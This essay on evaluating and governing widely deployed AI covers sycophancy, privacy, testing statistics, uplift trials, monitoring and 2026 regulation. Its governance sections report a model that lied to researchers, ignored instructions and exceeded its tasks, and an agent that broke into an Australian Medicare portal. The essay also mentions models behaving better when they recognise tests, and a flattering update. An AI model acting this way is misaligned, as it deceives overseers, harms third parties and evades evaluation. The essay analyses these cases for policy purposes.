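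AI advice can improve judgement too. Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, moved conspiracy believers towards the truth. But access to good advice isn't always enough. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic cases, while doctors who could consult it scored 76% and doctors who couldn't scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance. Other doctors followed a model's wrong advice despite having training in how AI works. People benefit from an adviser only if they can tell when to listen to it, and a sycophantic adviser makes that harder.

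### Privacy and the people nearby

AI glasses can warn their wearer not to take ibuprofen with the warfarin on the counter only if they scan the counter and read the patient's name on the label. If the name is a flatmate's, the wearer can probably take the ibuprofen, but the glasses have now recorded that the flatmate, who may never have agreed to use an AI assistant, takes a blood thinner.

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. When the wearer asks about something in view, the glasses take a picture and send it to Meta's computers, because the models that answer such questions are too large to run on the glasses. Meta confirmed in 2024 that it may train its AI on images people share with the assistant. A small light shows bystanders that the camera is recording, but not where the picture will go. They can refuse only by leaving or by asking the wearer to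 stop.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why this can be wrong even if nothing in the picture was secret. Information is always shared in some setting, such as a clinic or a friend's kitchen, and each setting has norms about where it may go. Her method works roughly like this:

1. Describe the flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes.
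2. Compare the flow with the norms of the setting. A departure from them is a reason for suspicion.
3. Ask whether the new flow nevertheless serves the people involved, and the purposes of the setting, better than the old norms did.

Suppose a guest wearing the glasses asks for a recipe in a friend's kitchen, and the picture includes a box of the friend's antidepressants. A guest might notice the box anyway, and the norm is to say nothing. The glasses send this health information to a company without the friend's knowledge, and a recipe isn't a good enough reason to do that. If the guest were blind and needed a description of the room, sending the picture would be much easier to justify under the third step, but the glasses could still blur the label or delete the picture afterwards.

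Mrs Karimi's household robot is a harder case because it has to watch her at night to learn that she leans on the table. People expect a carer to know about a fall risk, so telling Tom might be appropriate. But she may not expect anyone to hear what she does at night, so the robot should ask her before telling him. Selling the same observation to a furniture company would fail the second and third steps.

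One difficulty is that norms change. If most people wore cameras, being recorded in a friend's kitchen might become normal, and it would no longer count as a problem under the second step. It could still count as one under the third step, but only if people agree about what a friend's kitchen is for.

There is less evidence about bystanders than about users. In 2014 Tamara Denning and colleagues interviewed 31 people in cafés where a researcher was wearing a mock-up of augmented-reality glasses. Most were either indifferent or negative, and many wanted to be asked before anyone recorded them. The indifference is the main finding that suggests bystanders may not mind, but those people were reacting to a camera, not to an AI that could interpret the footage. In 2018 Noah Apthorpe and colleagues used Nissenbaum's theory to survey 1,731 Americans on the acceptability of 3,840 possible flows of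 information from smart home devices. Flows were more acceptable with the owner's consent, which is separate from a guest's consent, and less acceptable when the information was used for advertising.

Users disclose a lot. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and emotional conversations increased that comfort over the month. Letting the model use earlier conversations did not make it more likeable or helpful, so for short chats, at least, a developer could store much less without losing anything users valued. A home assistant needs more memory because it has to store details such as where the table was yesterday.

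The privacy risk also depends on how much the model understands. An older system might have recorded the flatmate's medicine box as a small white rectangle, while one that understands medicines could infer from the same picture that the flatmate has a heart condition.

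## Methods for assessing systems in wide use

A laboratory test can show whether a pair of AI glasses reads medicine labels correctly. It can't show whether wearers will follow the glasses' advice, or what will happen to their flatmates' privacy once millions of people own a pair. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, therefore sort evaluations into three layers by what they examine:

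- Capability is what the model can do and how often it goes wrong.
- Human interaction is what happens when particular people use the system for a particular purpose.
- Systemic impact is what happens to institutions, the economy and the environment when a great many people use it.

The tests of chatbots' answers to voting questions before the 2026 midterms belong to the capability layer. A study of whether wrong answers made people miss a deadline would belong to the human interaction layer, and a study of the effect on turnout would belong to the systemic impact layer. A good capability score doesn't rule out harm, because a chatbot that solves every problem correctly can still leave pupils unable to solve them alone.

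Some effects are almost impossible to detect until researchers look at a whole society. If an assistant made each user half a percentage point less likely to vote, researchers would almost certainly miss the effect in a trial with 1,000 people, but it would mean 5,000 fewer votes per million users.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the safety evaluations existing in October 2023 and found that most tested only capability. Only four covered audio output, and none covered video. Trials of tutoring, companionship and flattery have since added substantial evidence about human interaction, but there still seems to be much less about systemic impact.

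### Why tests before release miss rare harms

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion conversations a day would include 300,000 failures.

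To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million conversations, a developer needs about 3 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total. A system that fails once in a million conversations would fail about 1,000 times a day if it held a billion conversations a day.

Grading 3 million conversations at one minute each would take one person about 25 working years, so developers increasingly use a second model as the grader. If that grader misses half of the failures, a test of *n* conversations with no detected failures supports an upper bound of only 6/*n* on the failure rate.

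Testers need far fewer tests if they know where a failure is likely to occur. Suppose the one-in-a-million failure happens only when people ask about blood thinners, which they do in one conversation in 10,000. The model then gets one in 100 of those conversations wrong, and 300 tests about blood thinners without a failure would rule out that rate. But this works only for dangers somebody has already thought of.

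The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in real use.

### Uplift studies

An uplift study compares what people can do with AI help and without it. These studies are especially important for assessing biological weapons risk, because a model's score on a biology exam can't show whether a beginner using the model could do the laboratory work.

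*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off.

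Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no technical instruction, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded their samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, though this difference could be due to chance. They also got further through the procedures, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical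 task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. This left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed roughly 320 people in each group.

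The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that on computer-based problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given participants wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so at least one of the obstacles in the 2025 trial has shrunk. Another may be manual skill, which laboratory work requires and a chatbot can't easily teach. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Only another trial could show how many more beginners would now succeed.

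Such trials are slow: this one ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Finding people who will work without AI is also getting harder. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids both problems by comparing a newer model with an older one. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A series of these comparisons could show how uplift changes from model to model, but multiplying the results together would be unreliable because the users and the way they work would change too.

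### Staged release and field trials

Developers can learn from real use before everyone depends on a system. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., 2026), written almost entirely by Google employees, recommends doing this in steps. In a silent shadow trial, the system produces answers during real work, but they don't affect anyone's care. Next, a few clinics use the system in a pilot, and then the developer extends it to more users in stages. Before each phase, clinicians and developers agree on the results the system must achieve to move on, with stricter standards where mistakes are more dangerous.

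If a developer first releases a system to 1% of users, and those users have 10 million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about ten times a day. That is frequent enough for a developer who is looking for it to notice. After a week, the failure will have affected about 70 conversations, compared with 7,000 if the system had been released to everyone at once.

A staged release can only catch problems that its measures detect, though. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recount that the new version had encouraged users to stop taking their medication and had endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI said afterwards that it had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Because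 people tend to prefer flattery, the users' approval was a poor test of the update's safety.

Slow effects such as skill loss or loneliness won't show up in a two-week stage. To detect them, researchers need a field trial with a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. If a developer can't supply everyone at once, researchers can draw lots to decide who gets the system first and compare them with those still waiting. If everyone already has it, researchers can pay a randomly chosen group to stop using it, as in the 2026 trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks.

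People in a trial also influence one another. If half of a class gets an AI tutor, they may share its answers with the other half, so researchers often randomise whole classes. With *m* pupils in each class and a correlation ρ between classmates' results, they need

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as many pupils for the same precision. For classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, this is 3.4, so a trial with 1,000 pupils is about as informative as one with 294 independent pupils.

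Researchers can hardly ever randomise whole countries, so to study effects on elections or labour markets they mostly compare places that adopted a system at different times, or study bans and outages. This evidence is weaker because early adopters differ from late ones in many other ways. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drafted by a committee that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes assessing AI's impact on society as a central goal of risk assessment. It recommends updating forecasts of that impact with findings from field tests and usage data.

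### Three kinds of monitoring data

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence on how a released system is used and what follows from its use. It relies on three kinds of data, which different organisations usually hold:

- Integration and usage data show which products and organisations run on a model, and how heavily. The model's developer has most of this.
- Application data show what people do with a particular product, including when they overrule it. The company that runs the product has this.
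- Impact and incident data show what happened afterwards. Hospitals, employers, courts and the people affected have this, if anyone recorded it.

If a hospital's prescription software misses a dangerous drug combination and a patient bleeds, the model's developer may see only that a customer sent some text. The software company can see that a pharmacist accepted the recommendation, and the hospital can see the bleed. Calculating how often the software causes bleeding requires dividing the number of bleeds it caused by the number of prescriptions it checked, but those figures are in different databases. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that this separation of data may limit monitoring in health care.

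They also doubt that complaints and serious incidents alone are enough. Patients may not realise that the software was involved. People's questions also change as they get used to a system, so a developer's pre-release tests gradually become less relevant.

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that collects news stories from around the world. Both of these public incident databases mostly contain events that made the news. Their totals can rise because AI is causing more harm or because journalists are writing more about it, and neither records how often people used the systems safely.

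### Analysing conversations without reading them all

A developer could learn a great deal from its users' conversations, but many of these are private. Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, lets analysts see patterns without opening individual chats. It works roughly like this:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar conversations are close together.
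3. A method called *k*-means sorts the summaries into *k* groups. It repeatedly assigns each summary to the nearest group centre and then moves each centre to the average of its members.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each group.
5. The software discards groups with too few users, and analysts see only the groups that remain.

Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to search for, but it removes most evidence of very rare failures. In a batch of a million conversations, a one-in-a-million failure appears about once, and Clio either drops it because its group is too small or places it in a larger group about something else.

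Another technique, differential privacy, has the same drawback. Before publishing a count, the developer adds random noise so the result reveals almost nothing about whether any one person was included. If each person adds at most one to the count, a common version uses noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about 10, which hardly matters for a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 3 meaningless.

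To find rare and serious harms, a developer needs software that looks for them specifically and a few people with permission to read what it flags. Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's account, because only the developer has the conversations.

### Evidence from the people affected

Three recent proposals collect evidence from people instead of relying mainly on the developer's records. Each of them misses different people.

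The most elaborate is a procedure that Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027), in *CIRCLE*, presented at a 2026 conference. The name comes from its six stages, which they illustrate with a school that is considering a chatbot:

1. Contextualize: Teachers, school leaders and the community explain what matters to them. In the example, they worry that teachers and pupils will defer to the chatbot's judgement.
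2. Identify: Evaluators turn this worry into something they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks a quiz that the chatbot wrote, and plan how to collect the evidence.
3. Represent: A varied group of teachers tries the chatbot in realistic conditions, and automated tests of the same situations can run alongside.
4. Compare: Evaluators score the transcripts and quiz results using shared definitions, and compare them with the automated tests.
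5. Learn: They discuss the findings with the schools in plain language, so that the schools can decide what to do.
6. Extend: Monitoring continues for individuals, classrooms, schools and the whole district, and new problems go back to the first stage.

Each stage produces a document for the next, so readers can trace a number in the findings back to the concern that prompted it. CIRCLE has better construct validity than a benchmark because evaluators start from what they want to know rather than from an existing test. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that CIRCLE is slower and more expensive than automated testing. Their school example is an illustration, so it provides no evidence about how well the procedure works.

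Its participants have volunteered, signed consent forms and had training, so they will probably use the chatbot more carefully than a tired teacher would on a Sunday night. People who avoid AI are also less likely to volunteer. Schwartz and colleagues suggest recruiting extra non-users and giving their answers more weight, but weighting makes the results less precise. If 40% of a district's teachers never use AI but only 10 of the 100 participants are non-users, each non-user needs a weight of four and each user a weight of two-thirds, which makes the result about as precise as a survey of 50 people.

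Under aggregated individual reporting, proposed by Dai and colleagues, anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience to an administrator, who looks for patterns in the reports over time. Certain patterns then lead to action. The administrator can be the system's developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government agency. A developer can fix a problem fastest but may prefer to ignore it. An outsider can apply public pressure but has little information beyond the reports.

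The model for this is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report of heart inflammation after a COVID-19 vaccination proves little, since some people would have developed it anyway, but many reports together can reveal an unusual rate. Later analysis showed that the extra cases were concentrated among younger men, and Dai and colleagues argue that sorting the reports by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner. They contrast the vaccine system with an American database of complaints about banks. Each complaint is sent to the bank concerned, but as far as they know, the overall pattern of complaints has never led to enforcement. Similar reporting is possible for AI. In one hospital system, feedback from clinicians showed that software for writing medical notes tended to make mistakes about medicines taken on a schedule.

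User reports miss people who don't complain. Someone might think it rude to complain about a household robot, for example. If 2% of harmed users in one group report the harm and 0.5% do in another, 100 reports from each group represent 5,000 harmed people in the first and 20,000 in the second. People also can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, such as a wrong answer about medicines that they believed. Organised groups can flood a reporting system with false reports.

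The third proposal uses complaints and stories that people have already published. Jessica Dai, who led the work on individual reporting, also led the study of three years of posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. The researchers first use a sparse autoencoder, a kind of network also used to find concepts inside language models, to find recurring topics in the posts. A language model names each topic and marks the posts that fit it. The researchers then check whether the topic's frequency changed around the release of a new model.

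The numbers of posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about feeling attached to it both began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The two groups were mostly separate, with 2,253 posts about therapy, 2,926 about companionship and 364 about both.

Dai and colleagues also designed a monitor that could have detected the change as it happened. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable because running an independent test at the 5% level every day for 100 days gives a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. The monitor instead uses tests that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, here 10%, however long they run. When applied to the old posts, the monitor raised an alert about therapy on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update.

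This result is a little too favourable, because the researchers already knew that therapy would turn out to matter. An analyst in October 2024 would also have seen an alert about posts thanking ChatGPT, and might reasonably have ignored both alerts. The date of the therapy alert also depended on how well the software had learned to recognise the topic. When it used the topics it had learned from the first 16 weeks of posts, it never raised an alert about therapy.

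The forum overrepresents white and educated people as well as young men, and its users post about what they find noteworthy. Posts about programming declined, probably in part because using ChatGPT to write code had become ordinary, while subjects that people feel strongly about attract more posts. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI had found that only 1.9% of messages concerned such matters. The two figures are compatible because the share of messages measures how often people do something, while the share of complaints reflects how much some of them mind losing it, and neither measures how many people came to harm.

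### A plan for a household assistant

Suppose a company wants to sell an always-on assistant, with cameras and a microphone, to older people who live alone. According to Ziosi and colleagues, safety standards call for first defining the system's purpose, its likely misuses and the acceptable level of risk. Few AI developers list misuses systematically. For this assistant, the list should include a relative who uses it to spy on the resident and a salesman who uses it to learn what the resident worries about.

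The company should publish its claims, and the results that would make it stop, before it collects any data:

| Claim | Comparison | Measure | Pause or stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its advice about medicines is safe | Pharmacists' advice in the same situations | Share of advice that could cause serious harm | A panel traces one hospital admission to its advice |
| It prevents falls | Homes on a waiting list | Share of residents who fall within a year | An early check finds more falls with the assistant, with less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of so large a gap by chance |
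| It doesn't isolate residents | Homes on a waiting list | Loneliness scores and visits | The trial can't rule out a rise in loneliness of 0.2 standard deviations |
| Residents can manage without it | Homes on a waiting list | Mistakes with tablets while it is off for two days and a nurse checks | Residents make clearly more mistakes |
| It respects visitors | What visitors agreed to | Recordings that leave the home | Any recording leaves without permission |

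The assistant starts in silent mode in 300 homes. Whenever a resident handles medicines, it drafts advice without speaking, and pharmacists grade the drafts. If this happens twice a day in each home for four weeks, there will be 16,800 drafts. If none are dangerous, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 5,600. This is far too high for a mass release, because at that rate a million homes could get about 360 dangerous pieces of advice a day. The drafts from one home also aren't independent, since the same person takes the same tablets every day. If the company counts homes instead of drafts, it can rule out only a problem that affects more than 1% of homes.

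The next step is a year-long trial in 2,000 homes, half of which get the assistant immediately. About 30% of people over 65 fall each year. The trial needs about 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 24%, which leaves room for some people to drop out. It is much too small to detect a rare increase in serious bleeding, so the company should then expand in stages and arrange with hospitals to learn about admissions.

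Researchers should interview visitors and carers as well as residents, and phone the residents who never complain. Every update should run in silent mode first and then go to a small share of homes, because a mistake in a shared model would reach every home at once.

Mrs Karimi should be able to see and delete what the assistant has stored about her. Tom should see only what she agrees to share. Raw video should stay in the home and be deleted after a day or two, unless she releases a clip to help investigate an incident. The pharmacists see drafts without names, and an independent panel sees the results for both groups and can stop the trial. The company gets error reports and whatever it needs to meet its legal duties, but it doesn't see the comparison between the groups until the trial is over.

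If Mrs Karimi gets tired of the assistant and switches it off, the researchers should still ask her about her falls and count her in the group that received it. The people who stop using it may be the ones it helped least, and leaving them out would then make the assistant look better than it is.

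## Rules and institutions that decide on deployment

The company in the household assistant example wrote down in advance which results would make it stop. If sales were good, it could quietly abandon the list unless someone else had the power to enforce it. So any arrangement for governing deployment has to settle who may stop a release and what evidence they may act on. It also matters whether anyone's job includes dealing with harms such as lost skill, which appear only after many people have used a system for a long time.

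### OpenAI shelves its own model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on the internal tests. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

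This is good evidence that a company's own rules can stop a valuable product. But OpenAI wrote the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision, and no outsider could have overruled a decision to release it. OpenAI can also change the rules, and was already rewriting them in August. It paused its largest planned training run of one kind in the meantime, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Those changes made the rules stricter, but a company under more commercial pressure could loosen its rules just as quickly.

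OpenAI has two overlapping sets of rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework can go further than the law, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Where the older framework does go further than the law, the public mostly depends on OpenAI choosing to keep those commitments.

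Company tests are weakest on harms that develop slowly. Later in 2025, after withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Such a test may catch a model that encourages attachment in a single conversation, but it won't show how two years of daily use affects someone.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It took public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

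Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the breach on record | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 29 |
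| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). Hollingworth (2026) reports that Albanese also complained to Sam Altman, and that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

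If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within 15 days of discovering it, the government would have heard by 27 August, only two weeks earlier than it did. No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI found it by searching back through billions of test and training runs, so only better monitoring at the time could have caught it sooner.

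Most existing and proposed rules wouldn't have applied to the breach. California's law requires reports of "critical safety incidents", but the breach doesn't seem to qualify because the agent caused no death or injury, stole no model weights and apparently didn't deceive OpenAI. Even if it had qualified, the report would have gone to California's emergency services office, not to anyone in Canberra. OpenAI's June proposal covered only incidents involving deployed models, and this agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards.

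OpenAI has since changed its position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, supports a legal duty to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into, including during development. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on the same date, California time.

### What binds developers now

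The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They don't need permission to release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 concern the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices.

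Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. It lists four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other serious harms.

The Act is unusual in taking into account how widely people use a model. Its definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and to harm to society as a whole, and the Commission can consider the number of users when it decides which models to cover. A regulator could therefore ask about the risks of 100 hospitals relying on one model. But the four risks in the Code are mostly about what a single model can do, so developers have little reason to look for problems caused by widespread reliance unless the regulator asks.

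California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 operations), and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation but can't stop a release. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition excludes small harms spread across many people, such as ten thousand workers each getting slightly worse at their jobs.

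New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the European rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. California's governor, for example, vetoed a 2024 bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

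### Federal decisions without public rules

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but its government has still held back models. In June 2026 it froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid the same treatment, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners until the Commerce Department finished testing it.

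A way around the models' safeguards, which Amazon had flagged, triggered the freeze. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that government and industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious such a weakness was, and quotes a source who thought such a scale might have made the order unnecessary. By August the government had rules for federal reviews but kept them private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes complaints from companies that had to guess what the rules required. Officials could stop a release, but nobody outside government could check whether they had good reasons or treated competitors alike.

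### What the heads of three laboratories want

Between June and mid-July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published plans for regulating frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares each plan to an existing institution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a version of FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

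Suppose OpenAI had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra after all. The plans would have led to quite different results.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body funded mostly by the industry. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, so OpenAI could still have deployed Astra. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards, which were among Astra's reported faults, so the body might well have blocked Astra once testing was mandatory. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of 2026.

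OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for domestic law, would make federal testing mandatory but give the testers no power to approve or block a model. Under this blueprint, OpenAI would have had to publish the testers' findings and explain its response, and could then have released Astra. If the government had missed its deadline, OpenAI could have released the model anyway. Bad publicity might still have been a strong deterrent.

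Amodei's plan is more complicated than the comparison with aviation suggests. The framework in Anthropic (2026) covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. It requires an independent evaluation, but it offers a range of options for the power to block models and says governments could begin with a lighter version. In one option, an agency could act only if the evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if the developer or an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. A model that lies to its testers and exceeds its instructions might be unfit for sale without posing such a risk, so this plan could have let through the model that OpenAI's own rules stopped.

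Anthropic's position also seems to have softened. It had been circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than a bill already in Congress and might make it harder to block a dangerous model.

All three plans face the suspicion that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow. Anthropic's response is to cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. This protects start-ups, but it doesn't prevent the covered companies from shaping the standards in their favour. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends giving governments and civil society seats in the process. Even if the companies' intentions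 are honest, most of the thresholds and assessors on which OpenAI's blueprint depends don't exist yet, as Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

### Bills in Congress and a British proposal

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

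- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff has introduced, would require a licence before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican. It would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

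None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from June, when a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July, also aimed for uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

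The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Britain's "Manchester Compact" is at an earlier stage than any of the bills. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed it on 30 November 2026 and wants to pursue it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These are aims for a negotiation, so they cannot yet stop any deployment. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may have neither for some time.

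### Approval before release, or action after harm

The best argument for requiring approval is that some harms can't be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy that no regulator can recall. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra also depended on one company's willingness to lose money. The advocacy group ARI (2026), which wrote to the Senate in September with many other organisations, argues that the government should set binding standards and that independent auditors should examine models before companies deploy them, even internally.

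Medicine provides some support. In the early 1960s, the American drug reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, so the United States had very few of the birth defects that thalidomide caused in thousands of babies elsewhere. But regulators approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, mainly in people who had taken it for more than 18 months.

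The best objection to the argument for approval is that tests before release can't show harms that appear only later, as happened with Vioxx. AI models add a problem that pills don't have, because they may recognise a test and behave better during it. Official approval could then make people trust a system more than the evidence justifies. Approval alone is therefore not enough, but that is not a good reason to skip tests that would catch harms detectable before release, such as those of thalidomide.

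Supporters of acting on observed harm can argue that regulators learn what goes wrong instead of guessing, and that useful products reach people sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly prefer resilience to prevention. But somebody has to observe the harm, and OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had broken into a government portal. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, are even harder to observe because nobody reports them. Acting on observed harm works well for visible, reversible mistakes, such as wrong voting deadlines, but badly for an epidemic or a system that people depend on too much to switch off.

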